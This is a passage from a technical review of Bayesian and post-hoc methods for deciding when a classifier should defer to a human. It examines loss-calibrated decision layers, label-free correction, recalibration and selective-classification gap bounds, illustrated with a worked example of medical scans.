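A second version sets the anchors and widths by bootstrapping, which means resampling the training data with replacement. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues drew five resampled datasets, refitted the approximate posterior to each and applied the standard rule. For each case, the anchor $\mu_n$ is the mean of the five decisions and the width $\sigma_n$ is their standard deviation. If the five decisions are 9.8, 9.8, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.3, the anchor is 10.0 and the width is 0.19. The penalty for moving that decision by 1 is about 28 times what it would be with a width of 1, so the network has little room to depart from the anchor where the refits agree.

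### Why the penalty counts as a prior

Training a network to minimise a penalised loss is ordinary machine learning. The Bayesian reading comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, who extend Bayes' rule to problems that have a loss but no likelihood. Applied to the network's weights, their update is

$$p(\omega \mid D) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(y_n, h_n)\right) p(\omega)^{\lambda_1}, \qquad \lambda_1 = N\lambda$$

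Weights that cause large losses become less plausible, just as parameter settings that predict the data badly do under Bayes' rule. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda_1$ is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues argue for the exponential form from coherence, the requirement that updating on two batches of data in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. The exponential meets this requirement because $\exp(-a)\exp(-b) = \exp(-(a+b))$. Taking the negative logarithm of the formula and dividing by $N$ gives the training objective above, so training finds the peak of this distribution.

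Coherence doesn't make the decisions accurate, however. Bissiri and colleagues define the target of the update as whatever minimises expected loss under the true data distribution, whether or not the model is right. The loss term therefore trains the network to correct every error it can, including those caused by misspecification, and only the prior keeps it close to the model.

Unusually, this prior also has one term for each training case. An ordinary prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but this prior grows with the data, so its influence never weakens. Whether that helps or harms depends on how good the anchor is.

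### The experiments

The first test used listening records from the music service last.fm. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) designed it for a rival method in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*. The data record, on a logarithmic scale, how often each of 1,000 listeners played each of 100 popular artists. The model describes each listener and each artist by 20 numbers, and predicts each entry from the products of the listener's numbers and the artist's. It uses a mean-field posterior. The model was fitted to a random half of the entries and tested on the other half.

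For tilted losses with $t$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the network cut the average test loss by 7–24% compared with the standard rule. Loss-calibrated variational inference, a competing method that adapts the posterior to the loss, had reduced it by 1–4%. A simpler layer that only changed which quantile to report gave no notable improvement. Under squared loss, the unpenalised network overfitted, and with the penalty it only matched the standard rule.

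Misspecification is a likelier explanation for the network's gain here than approximation error. At $t = 0.5$, where the gain was at least 7%, the best decision is the median. The model's noise is symmetric, so the median of each prediction should be close to the mean even if the distribution is too narrow. Variances that are too small therefore can't easily explain the gain. If the means had been badly wrong, the network would probably have gained under squared loss too. But play counts can't fall below zero, and many listeners will never have played a given artist, so the real outcomes are probably skewed in a way that symmetric noise can't represent. A comparison with an exact posterior would have shown which explanation is right, but the experiment didn't have one.

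The second test did have a good reference, a posterior sampled by HMC for a multilevel model of radon measurements from Minnesota homes. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues stopped variational inference early, at different points, to produce approximations of varying quality. After about 10,000 iterations, the standard rule did as well with the variational posterior as with HMC. The unpenalised network did fairly well even with very poor approximations, but overfitting kept it from reaching the optimum. With the bootstrap prior, the network reduced the loss for poor approximations and matched the optimum for good ones.

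At 1,000 iterations, the loss was also virtually identical for every penalty strength $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100. A network under a very strong penalty can do little except copy its anchors, which are averages over five refits, so some of the gain may have come from the averaging. Testing the averaged decisions on their own would show how much the network added. The radon test provides little evidence about mean-field shrinkage, since the standard rule needed no correction once the inference had converged.

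The third test used spectroscopy data on corn and a sparse regression model, in which most coefficients are assumed to be near zero. Variational inference is unreliable for this model, and its result depends on the random starting point. In 7 of 10 runs, every decision method did well. In the other 3, the inference failed and the standard rule had very high losses, but the network still made nearly optimal decisions under both squared and tilted loss. Because the network takes only quantiles as input, it could do this only if the failed predictions still separated high outcomes from low ones, or if a constant guess was almost as good. Rerunning the inference from another starting point might also have worked, if someone had noticed the failure.

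In the last test, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues deliberately fitted a straight line to strongly curved data. The posterior had no approximation error, so a network that corrected only approximation error would have changed nothing. The unpenalised network's decisions instead followed the curve. This was possible because each position on a sloping line has its own predicted value. If the line is $y = 2x$, a prediction of 0.6 means $x$ is 0.3, and the network can learn the right answer for that $x$ from the data. A strong enough penalty brought the decisions back to the line.

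All four experiments test point decisions under regression losses, and none tests deferral. The method partly inspired *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), which did include tests with a reject option. Vadera and colleagues say the original method is hard to apply to large Bayesian neural networks. Their correction is trained on unlabelled inputs, which are easy to collect, but without labels it cannot detect, for example, a true error of 8% where the predicted error is 2%.

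### Adapting the network to deferral

For a classifier, the input to the layer would be the class probabilities. With two labels, that is a single number, compared with 20 quantiles for a regression prediction. The layer could also receive quantiles of the predicted error across draws from the posterior. An average predicted error of 20% can mean that every draw gives 20%, or that most draws are confident and a few strongly disagree. Chow's rule needs only the average if the posterior is exact, but if it is approximate, disagreement between draws might help identify cases where the average is wrong.

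The output would be a score $s$, with the system acting when $s$ is positive and deferring otherwise. The loss would be the cost table of Chow's rule, in which a deferral costs $r$. This loss jumps when $s$ crosses zero and is flat everywhere else, so gradual adjustments to the network have nothing to follow. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, train on a smooth substitute. With the classifier fixed, one version is

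$$z\,\log(1+\exp(s)) + r\,\log(1+\exp(-s))$$

where $z$ is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The first term penalises acting on wrong answers, and the second penalises deferring. If cases of some kind have a true error rate of $e$, setting the derivative of the average to zero gives

$$s = \log\frac{r}{e}$$

The score is positive exactly when the error rate is below the deferral cost, so minimising the smooth loss gives Chow's rule with the true error rate in place of the predicted one. With a deferral cost of 5%, the scores for the batch of scans would be 1.61 for the clear scans, 0.51 for the ordinary ones, −0.47 for those from the older machine and −1.79 for the damaged ones. The layer would correctly act on the first two kinds and defer the other two.

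Mao and colleagues prove that a nearly minimal smooth loss guarantees a nearly minimal deferral cost, within limits set by the family of functions the layer can represent. In their tests on three image datasets, this two-stage method consistently beat the leading methods that treat deferral as an extra label. Those tests used ordinary classifiers without a posterior, and the deferral function received the image as input. A layer that receives the input can distinguish an older machine's scan from a clear one even when their predicted errors are the same, but its decisions can also depend less on the model.

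The penalty needs adapting too. In regression, a decision can move a little way from its anchor, but there is nothing between acting and deferring. The natural place for the anchor is the score, where the approximate posterior's predicted error $\hat{e}$ gives $\hat{s} = \log(r/\hat{e})$. Each case then contributes

$$z\,\log(1+\exp(s)) + r\,\log(1+\exp(-s)) + \lambda_1\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

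Errors are rare in the cases that matter most, so the layer needs many labels. Suppose it trains on 50 scans from the older machine, where the true error rate is 8%. There is a 23% chance that at most two answers are wrong. The observed error rate would then be 4% or less, and an unpenalised layer would learn to act. With 200 scans, the chance of this mistake falls to about 4%.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues keep only the single best network, so the output doesn't show how many labels support a decision. *Careful Judge* (2026) has a possible remedy. It corrects a fixed AI's probability with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain away from its training cases, and averages over the possible corrections. The averaging tends to pull the probability towards 50% where labels are scarce, so a system that applied Chow's rule to the result would defer more often there.

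### Training on the data that fitted the posterior

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues describe fitting both the posterior and the network to the same dataset. This is risky for deferral because a model usually makes fewer errors on data it has seen. A large classifier may get every training case right. Then $z$ is always 0, acting has zero loss and deferring has a loss of 5%, so without a penalty the layer learns never to defer. On the batch of 1,000 new scans, that policy would have a total loss of 57, compared with 26 for the right decisions.

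Bissiri and colleagues also assume that the data are independent of the information behind the prior, but here the prior's anchors come from a posterior already computed from the same outcomes.

The simplest solution is to train the layer on labelled cases that the model has never seen. When labels are scarce, cross-fitting wastes fewer of them. It divides the data into five parts, fits the posterior to four, predicts the fifth, and rotates until every case has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. The bootstrap already refits the posterior five times, so reusing those fits would take almost no extra computation. Each resampled dataset omits about 37% of the cases, so roughly 90% of all cases are missing from at least one of the five and could be predicted by a model that didn't train on them. A statistical guarantee for the final threshold would still need separate held-out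 data.

### A pull towards an overconfident rule

The penalty prevents overfitting by keeping the layer close to the approximate posterior. Where the posterior is overconfident, this pulls the layer toward acting on cases it should defer. The older machine's scans have a predicted error of 2%, so their anchor is $\log(5/2) = 0.92$, which strongly favors acting, while the correct score is −0.47. With a width of 1, the layer defers these scans only if $\lambda_1$ is below about 0.016. Above that, it acts on them even with unlimited training data, because the penalty acts as a prior whose influence doesn't shrink as the data grows.

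The bootstrap can make the problem worse. It measures how much decisions vary when the data vary, but an approximation can make the same mistake on every resampled dataset. A mean-field posterior always leaves out correlations, so the five refits may agree closely on the wrong answer. The penalty would then be strictest where the approximation was most consistently wrong. For example, if the refits' scores for the older machine's scans had a standard deviation of 0.2, the layer would defer only if $\lambda_1$ were below about 0.0007.

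Lowering $\lambda_1$ weakens the protection against overfitting everywhere. Another option is a more cautious anchor. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews a rule for choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all distributions within a set KL divergence of the model's. With a limit of 0.02, the predicted errors of 1%, 2% and 3% for the clear, older-machine and ordinary scans become worst-case errors of 3.6%, 5.4% and 7.0%.

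| Kind of scan | True error | Decision with the usual anchor | Decision with the cautious anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | Act | Act |
| Ordinary | 3% | Act | Act |
| Older machine | 8% | Act | Defer |
| Damaged | 30% | Defer | Defer |

The table shows what the layer would learn from ample data with $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and a width of 1. The cautious anchor gives the right decisions at a strength where the usual anchor fails. Without the layer, the worst-case rule would do much worse. It would defer the ordinary scans too, because it raises every predicted error without changing their order.

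The limit of 0.02 suits this example because the true error rates are known. In practice, such a limit is hard to choose. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) criticises such neighbourhoods as "rather abstract objects" and suggests that their size can only be set case by case.

### Whether the layer should correct the model

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues wanted the network to correct approximation errors but not misspecification, because people interpret Bayesian models. An analyst who sees a linear relationship in a model expects the decisions to follow it. If the network's decisions follow a curve instead, the model no longer explains them.

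Watson and Holmes, by contrast, argue that the importance of a model's errors depends on the decision at hand, and they count variational methods among techniques that are "misspecified by design". On this view, an error matters because of its effect on the decision, whether it comes from approximation or misspecification. For example, misreading a scan harms the patient just as much if the exact posterior would have led to the same mistake.

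For deferral, the second view seems stronger, at least when the correction leads to more deferral. If the straight line fits badly in one region, a safeguard should hand over the cases from that region. An unnecessary deferral also has a loss of only 0.05, while an unnecessary decision to act can have a loss of 1. But a correction for misspecification is a pattern that the layer found in its training cases, and there is no model from which to work out where else the pattern holds. Because of the correction, a hospital may also see no need to repair a model that is wrong about the older machine.

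The data don't determine how faithful the layer should be. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which picks the value with the lowest loss on cases left out of training. In the straight-line experiment, following the curve gives a lower loss, so cross-validation would tend to choose a weak penalty and let the network override the model. Anyone who wants a faithful layer has to set the penalty higher than cross-validation would.

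To make only the narrow correction, one could train the layer on simulated data instead. This would involve drawing parameters from the prior, generating a dataset from the model, running the approximate inference, and training the layer on further simulated outcomes. Because the model is correct by construction for these data, the layer can learn only about approximation error. This approach would require repeating the inference many times, and the layer would not learn to correct any errors that the exact posterior also makes on the older machine's scans.

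As a compromise for safety, the layer could be allowed to add deferrals but never remove them, so the system would act only when neither Chow's rule nor the layer defers. This gives the right decisions for the batch of scans, since the only correction needed to Chow's rule is to defer the older machine's scans. The number of errors among accepted cases can't rise, although the error rate can if the layer defers too many easy cases. However, the system keeps every unnecessary deferral that an overcautious posterior produces. Logging each case where the layer overrules Chow's rule would also show the model's developers where to look for faults.

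## Correcting predicted probabilities for a known deferral cost

Vadera and colleagues tested their label-free correction on a task with an option to refer, so their paper is the closest published test of corrected predictions used for deferral. They left the posterior unchanged for a conceptual reason, which is that assigning different costs to a referral gives two users no reason to hold different beliefs about the images.

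### The objective and the algorithm

The correction is a neural network that takes the input itself and returns a new set of class probabilities, $q(y \mid x)$. Here $q$ is a distribution over labels, not over parameters, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the predictive distribution from the approximate posterior. Vadera and colleagues turn each cost $\ell(c, y)$ of making decision $c$ when the truth is $y$ into a utility, $u(c, y) = M - \ell(c, y)$, where $M$ is at least as large as the worst cost. With $M = 1$ and a deferral cost of 5%, a correct answer has a utility of 1, a deferral 0.95 and an error 0. The network is trained to maximise

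$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q(y \mid x_n)}\big[\log u(c_n, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x_n)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_n)\big) \Big)$$

The first term pushes $q$ towards outcomes in which the decision turns out well, and the second penalizes $q$ for moving away from $p$. The formula averages over hypothetical outcomes $y$ drawn from $q$ and uses no observed labels, whereas the layer in the previous section learned from real outcomes.

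Training alternates between two steps. For each input in a small batch, the algorithm picks the decision with the lowest expected cost under the current $q$. With those decisions fixed, it then adjusts the network's weights slightly to increase the objective. In use, the system runs $q$ once and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost.

The distilled version avoids averaging over many sampled networks each time. It trains a single "student" network to imitate the averaged predictions while the sampler is still running, and uses the student in place of $p$.

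The experiments also simplify the first term. With $M = 1$, the utility of an error is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. A first-order expansion replaces $\log u$ with $-\ell/M$ plus a constant, which gives the linearised objective

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{\ell(c, y)}{M}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

### What the objective can change

Vadera and colleagues show that, for a fixed decision, the best $q$ is $p$ rescaled by the utility. They don't go on to ask which decision then wins, but the calculation is short. Suppose the network is flexible enough to fit every input separately. Putting the best $q$ back into the original objective leaves, for each input,

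$$\max_q\,(\ldots) = \log \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(c, y)$$

This is the logarithm of the expected utility under $p$, so the decision that maximises it is the ordinary Bayes decision under $p$. For a predicted error of $e$, acting scores $\log(1 - e)$ and deferring scores $\log 0.95$, so acting scores higher when $e$ is below 5%, which is Chow's rule again. The correction changes the probabilities but not the decisions, and the system still acts on the older machine's scans at a predicted error of 2%.

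The linearised objective does change something. Its best $q$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\exp(-\ell(c, y)/M)$, and the same substitution gives

$$\text{act: } \log\left(1 - e + e\,\exp(-1/M)\right) \qquad \text{defer: } -\,r/M$$

Acting wins when

$$e < \frac{1 - \exp(-r/M)}{1 - \exp(-1/M)}$$

For $M = 1$ and $r = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0488/0.632, or 7.7%, so the linearised objective defers less often than Chow's rule. The expansion reduces the penalty for an error from infinity to 1 but barely changes the penalty for a deferral, which goes from 0.051 to 0.050.

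| $M$ | Predicted error above which deferring wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 5.0% |

The effect fades as $M$ grows because a larger $M$ shrinks the cost term relative to the KL term. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues had found the same dependence in their method for adapting a variational posterior to a loss, which adapts the posterior most when $M$ equals the largest loss. They also warn that linearising may break the lower bound that justifies the objective. Vadera and colleagues' algorithm sets $M$ to the largest loss, which is 1 in the referral task.

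Raising the deferral threshold from 5% to 7.7% makes the safeguard defer less often. This helps only if the posterior overestimates error, as mean-field posteriors can on familiar inputs. For 1,000 cases with a predicted error of 6%, deferring counts as 50 errors. Acting produces 60 errors if the predictions are right, but 40 if the true error rate is 4%. If the posterior is overconfident, the threshold needs to be lowered instead.

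The alternating algorithm may never reach this optimum. Suppose $q$ starts equal to $p$ and a case has a predicted error of 6%, so the algorithm defers it. A deferral costs the same whatever the label, so the cost term doesn't change $q$, the KL term holds it at $p$, and the case stays deferred. If the network instead starts by acting, the objective lowers its estimate of the error, and it can keep acting on cases with a predicted error of up to about 12.5%. Between 5% and 12.5%, the decision therefore depends on where training began. In the distilled referral experiment, Vadera and colleagues started $q$ as a copy of the student, so a fully flexible network would have kept making the student's decisions.

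The corrected probabilities also no longer work as probabilities. When the system acts, the best $q$ multiplies the odds of an error by $\exp(-1)$, or 0.37, which turns a predicted error of 4% into 1.5%. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes belief posteriors, which describe uncertainty about outcomes, from decision posteriors, which are randomised rules for choosing. A cost-tilted $q$ is a decision posterior, so a radiologist shouldn't read its 1.5% as the chance of being wrong.

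### The experiments

Vadera and colleagues report lower costs in nearly every comparison, although by this calculation the method should achieve very little. Their smallest test used synthetic points from two overlapping clusters, 90 negative and 10 positive. A missed positive cost 1 and a false alarm cost 0.1, with no option to defer. They trained the correction on 500 unlabelled points spread evenly over the plane and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

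| Inference method | Cost before | Cost after | Average paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.019 ± 0.011 | 0.016 ± 0.010 | 0.0015 ± 0.001 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.017 ± 0.009 | 0.001 ± 0.006 |
| Laplace | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.005 |

The spreads overlap almost completely. Pairing the runs should help, since each pair shares its data, but for two of the three methods the paired difference is still much smaller than its spread. For variational inference, the paired difference is also only about half of what the two averages imply, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Even a drop of 0.003 amounts to only three fewer false alarms among 100 test points. The objective also favours too high a threshold here. The Bayes rule flags a point as positive when its probability exceeds 9.1%, while the linearised optimum requires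 13.1% and would miss more positives.

The referral experiment used CIFAR-10, with each image rotated by a random angle of up to 30 degrees to make the task harder. The posterior was a set of 30 networks sampled with stochastic gradient HMC, a variant of HMC that works on small batches of data and needs less computation. Vadera and colleagues compared the correction with the uncorrected sampler and with a version of the sampler that builds the costs into the posterior. The correction had the lowest average cost at every referral cost they tried, and the highest accuracy on the images it kept. Replacing the full posterior with the distilled student made no visible difference. Retraining the correction for a new referral cost took much less time than rerunning the cost-adjusted sampler.

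These results are harder to dismiss than the synthetic ones, but they provide little evidence about a cautious system because most of the plotted referral costs are 20% or higher, well above the 5% in the scan example. Accuracy on the kept images is also hard to interpret unless coverage is shown with it.

In another experiment, Vadera and colleagues replaced between 30% and 70% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) with random ones. Each error carried a loss of 1, or 0.7 if the system wrongly chose one of two favoured classes. The correction was only marginally better than the uncorrected posterior at the lowest corruption levels. It beat all the alternatives at moderate levels, and every method's performance collapsed at the highest.

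The last experiment labelled each pixel in street scenes filmed from a car. It penalized wrong answers of "car", "pedestrian" or "cyclist" less than other mistakes, so that the system would err on the side of seeing obstacles. The correction matched the true outlines of all three better than the baselines did, and it ran much faster than averaging 30 networks. But the appendix shows that the sampler started from a network trained on labelled images with 1.4 times the usual weight on those three classes, so some of the preference for obstacles was already in the posterior before the correction. Neither this experiment nor the one with corrupted labels had an option to defer.

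### Where the gains could come from

If a perfectly fitted correction would change almost nothing, the gains presumably come from the trained network's imperfect fit. This is inference, since none of the experiments isolates the cause, but the referral results hint at it strongly. With ten classes, the predicted error can't exceed 0.9, so Chow's rule never defers when the referral cost is higher than that. The corrected network was still ahead at a referral cost of about 1, where the plots end. There were no deferrals to improve at that cost, so the network must have been classifying images better.

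One likely source is smoothing. An average over 30 sampled networks is noisy, and a single network trained to imitate it will tend to give similar inputs similar answers. Suppose 1,000 scans all have a true error of 4%, but noise gives half of them a predicted error of 2% and the other half 6%. With a deferral cost of 5%, Chow's rule acts on the first half and defers the second, for a total cost of 45 (20 from errors and 25 from deferrals). A network that evened out the noise would predict 4% for every scan and act on all of them, reducing the cost to 40 without using any labels.

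The same smoothing raises the cost if the posterior is overconfident. If the true error were 8%, the smoothed predictions would cost 80, while the noisy ones would cost 40 + 25 = 65 because the noise would cause half the cases to be deferred by accident.

Distillation can also improve accuracy. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, retrained the last layer of an image classifier using only the original classifier's predictions as targets. The retrained classifiers were 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the originals when half the labels were randomly corrupted, but very slightly less accurate on all three datasets when the labels were clean. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) attributes such gains to label averaging, in which the labels of similar pictures influence the training target for a mislabelled picture.

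Das and Sanghavi also prove, for two classes and under some assumptions about the data, that the student beats the teacher only in a middle band of corruption, because the teacher is already right at lower levels and both fail at higher ones. Vadera and colleagues similarly found that the correction helped most at moderate corruption. The correction also beat the student, which they included as a baseline in that experiment, so the cost term might have helped. But the correction was trained to imitate the student, which makes it a second round of distillation, and extra rounds can help by themselves. When Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, repeated the process for ten generations on CIFAR-100, accuracy and log loss generally improved while the predictions became less confident.

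The choice of calibration inputs may matter too. For the referral task, Vadera and colleagues made ten randomly rotated copies of every image and trained both the student and the correction on them. They mention no such copies for the sampler in the appendix, so the corrected network may simply have been trained on more rotated images.

A simple control would settle much of this. The same network could be trained on the same inputs without the cost term, and Chow's rule applied to its output. If the costs fell by as much, the correction would be a good way to compress and smooth a posterior, but the known deferral cost would have contributed nothing to the reduction.

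None of these mechanisms can correct the predicted error for the older machine's scans, because a network that imitates the posterior also learns its prediction of 2%. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022) describes the general problem that a student trained on a teacher's labels learns the incorrect ones too.

### Later work on correction without labels

Vadera and colleagues set no limit on the accepted-case error rate and leave distribution shift to future work. Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Dist2ill*, tested the distillation part of this approach under shift, but without a deferral cost. They trained a single language model to reproduce the averaged predictions of a Bayesian one, without using labels in that step. On the science questions it was trained for, the student's calibration error was 2.6%, against 2.9% for its teacher. On college chemistry it was 13.7%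 against 16.7%, and on college physics 15.7% against 12.8%. The student was not consistently better calibrated than its teacher, and both had several times more calibration error on the unfamiliar subjects.

Other methods get new information from a second model instead of from labels. Training a language model to be a helpful assistant tends to make it overconfident, while the base model it came from is often better calibrated. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the base model to score the assistant's answers, and report 43% lower average calibration error than the best earlier label-free methods. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports results comparable to calibration with labels. Its method learns only from questions on which the two models agree, because matching their confidences on other questions can make the assistant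 underconfident. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, also use the questions on which the models disagree, weighted by how much other base models support the answer, and get lower calibration error in nearly all their tests.

This improves on imitating the posterior, since the base model can reveal an error that doesn't show in the assistant's own probabilities. It works only if the base model is well calibrated on the questions at hand, and checking that requires labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled cases without assumptions about how the data have shifted. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly argues, for prediction sets, that more unlabelled inputs show what the new cases look like but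 not which labels go with them.

The later paper *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) does attach a guarantee to a tilted Bayesian prediction. It tilts a predictive distribution to account for a change in how common different outcomes are, then sets the width of its prediction intervals from a weighted quantile of scores on calibration cases. The guarantee concerns interval coverage, not errors among accepted cases. It comes entirely from the quantile, which requires cases with known outcomes, while the tilt affects only how efficient the intervals are.

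## What recalibration can and cannot repair

Unlike Vadera and colleagues' correction, recalibration learns from labelled cases. It replaces each predicted error with the error rate of past cases with similar predictions. A recalibration map is a tiny decision layer that takes one number and returns another, which Chow's rule compares with the deferral cost.

### Rescaling keeps the order

Suppose the map $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher predicted error $\hat e$ always becomes a higher corrected one. Then for any threshold $\tau$,

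$$\hat e(x) \le \tau \iff \varphi(\hat e(x)) \le \varphi(\tau)$$

After recalibration, the system accepts the same cases at the threshold $\varphi(\tau)$ as it did at $\tau$ before. Coverage and the accepted-case error rate depend only on which cases the system accepts, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Recalibration can move the system to a better point on that curve, but it can't change which cases the system defers first.

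Moving along the curve can still reduce the loss substantially. For the model whose error estimates are all a quarter of the true values, recalibration reduces the loss from 32 to 26 at a deferral cost of 5%, just as lowering the threshold would.

The older machine's scans are harder to fix because the predicted errors rank them incorrectly. Isotonic regression, a popular recalibration method, fits the best non-decreasing map to past outcomes. Here, the true error falls from 8% to 3% as the predicted error rises from 2% to 3%, so the method merges the two kinds of scan and gives both their average, 5.5%. A map that could also decrease could give each prediction its own observed error rate.

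| Correction | Clear | Ordinary | Older machine | Damaged | Loss at a deferral cost of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 2% | 30% | 32 |
| Isotonic regression | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 30% | 30 |
| Observed rate for each prediction | 1% | 3% | 8% | 30% | 26 |

Isotonic regression does as well as the best single threshold, and no order-preserving map can do better. The last row works only because the batch has four distinct predictions with many cases each. Real scores rarely repeat, so this method requires grouping them into bins first. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for deferral, because all the cases in a bin get the same score and the system has to choose among them at random.

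When cases are ranked in the wrong order, a stricter threshold may not make the accepted cases safer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases if and only if no band of cases is more accurate than the cases with higher confidence, and recommends checking this on held-out data. The batch of scans barely passes this check, because tightening the limit on predicted error from 3% to 2% sends 200 ordinary scans to a radiologist but leaves the error rate on accepted cases at exactly 3.0%. The scans are still in the wrong order, so passing the check doesn't prove that the order is good.

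### Cases that share a score

Suppose 1,000 cases all have a predicted error rate of 2%, but half have a true error rate of 0% and half have 8%. Recalibration changes every prediction to 4%, which is right on average. If each deferral counts as 0.05 errors, the decision layer accepts every case, for an expected loss of 40 errors. Deferring only the riskier half would reduce the loss to 500 × 0.05 = 25. But the layer receives the same prediction for every case, so it can only accept them all, defer them all for a loss of 50, or defer some at random for an expected loss between 40 and 50.

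Recalibration is still useful here, because the hospital now knows to expect 40 errors instead of 20. At a deferral cost of 3%, it would also change the decision, because the corrected error estimate of 4% is above the threshold and the original 2% is below it. The system would then defer every case, for a loss of 30 instead of 40, though deferring only the riskier half would reduce the loss to 15. The score's inability to tell the halves apart matters more when there is a limit on the error rate among accepted cases. If the limit is 2%, a system with this score can't accept any sizeable share of the cases, while one that could tell the halves apart could accept two-thirds of them.

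The same limit applies to any decision layer, however large: it can't separate cases that its inputs don't distinguish. Let $z$ be whatever the layer receives, and $e(z)$ the average true error of the cases with that $z$. The best layer acts when $e(z)$ is below $r$, so its loss per case is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r, e(z))\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min(r, e(x))\right]$$

where $x$ is the full input. The inequality holds because averaging several errors before comparing them with $r$ can only hide differences that matter. In the example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is (0 + 0.05)/2 = 0.025. The two sides are equal if all the cases that share a $z$ call for the same decision, so a coarse input does no harm when it merges only errors of, say, 1% and 3%.

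A well-calibrated model can still miss differences between patients. If 4% of patients have a disease, predicting 4% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a disease model that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the average. Multicalibration, a stronger property, requires predictions to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups. Someone has to choose these groups, and the decision layer or the model needs inputs that identify them.

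### The gap to perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a system falls short of the perfect ordering, which puts every error last. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, this ordering gives perfect accuracy at any coverage $c$ up to $a$, and an accuracy of $a/c$ beyond that. The selective-classification gap is

$$\Delta(c) = \overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c) - \mathrm{acc}(c)$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c)$ is the accuracy with perfect ordering and $\mathrm{acc}(c)$ is the actual accuracy on the accepted cases. At 70% coverage, the predicted ranking of the scans gives an accepted-case accuracy of 97.0% instead of 100%, so the gap is 3.0 percentage points.

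Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

| Term | Where the lost accuracy comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Accepted cases that even the best possible classifier would get wrong | Cleaner or repeated labels, if the noise is in the labels |
| Approximation error | Accepted cases that a better classifier would get right | A larger or better-trained classifier |
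| Ranking error | Accepting the wrong cases | A more informative score |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | More test cases |
| Remaining slack | Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better training, and adaptation to the new cases |

"Approximation error" here means a weakness of the classifier, not the distance between an approximate posterior and the exact one.

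The proof starts by adding and subtracting one quantity. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the classifier's answer is right, $A$ the set of accepted cases, and $A^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. Then

$$\Delta(c) = \left(\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid A]\right)$$

The second bracket is the ranking error. The first bracket is at most the error rate in $A^*$, which is at most the error rate in $A$, because $A^*$ contains the safest cases. Every error in $A$ is either unavoidable or due to the classifier's weakness, which gives the first two terms of the table. The statistical term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over $n$ test cases is likely to be from its expected value.

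For the scans at 70% coverage, the first bracket is 1.6 points and the second is 1.4, adding up to the gap of 3.0. The theorem replaces the error rate in $A^*$ with the higher one in $A$. If no classifier could avoid these errors, the Bayes noise is 3.0 points and the sum is 4.4. Rabanser and Papernot call the result an "error budget", but its entries can add up to more than the gap. Not all of the gap is room for improvement either, because a score that gave every scan its true error would still be 1.6 points short of perfect ordering.

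The statistical term can be larger than everything else. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the version of Hoeffding's inequality in the proof allows an error of up to 4.9 points in each average. With 100,000 cases, the bound falls to 0.5 points.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's thesis, contains the most direct test of recalibration. It compares four scores on CIFAR-100, for a small convolutional network (CNN) and two larger networks. The raw confidence is the probability of the top label. Temperature scaling recalibrates that probability with a single number. Self-adaptive training changes the labels of uncertain examples during training, and the ensemble averages five networks. The gap in the table is the average over all coverage levels.

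| Network | Measure | Raw confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
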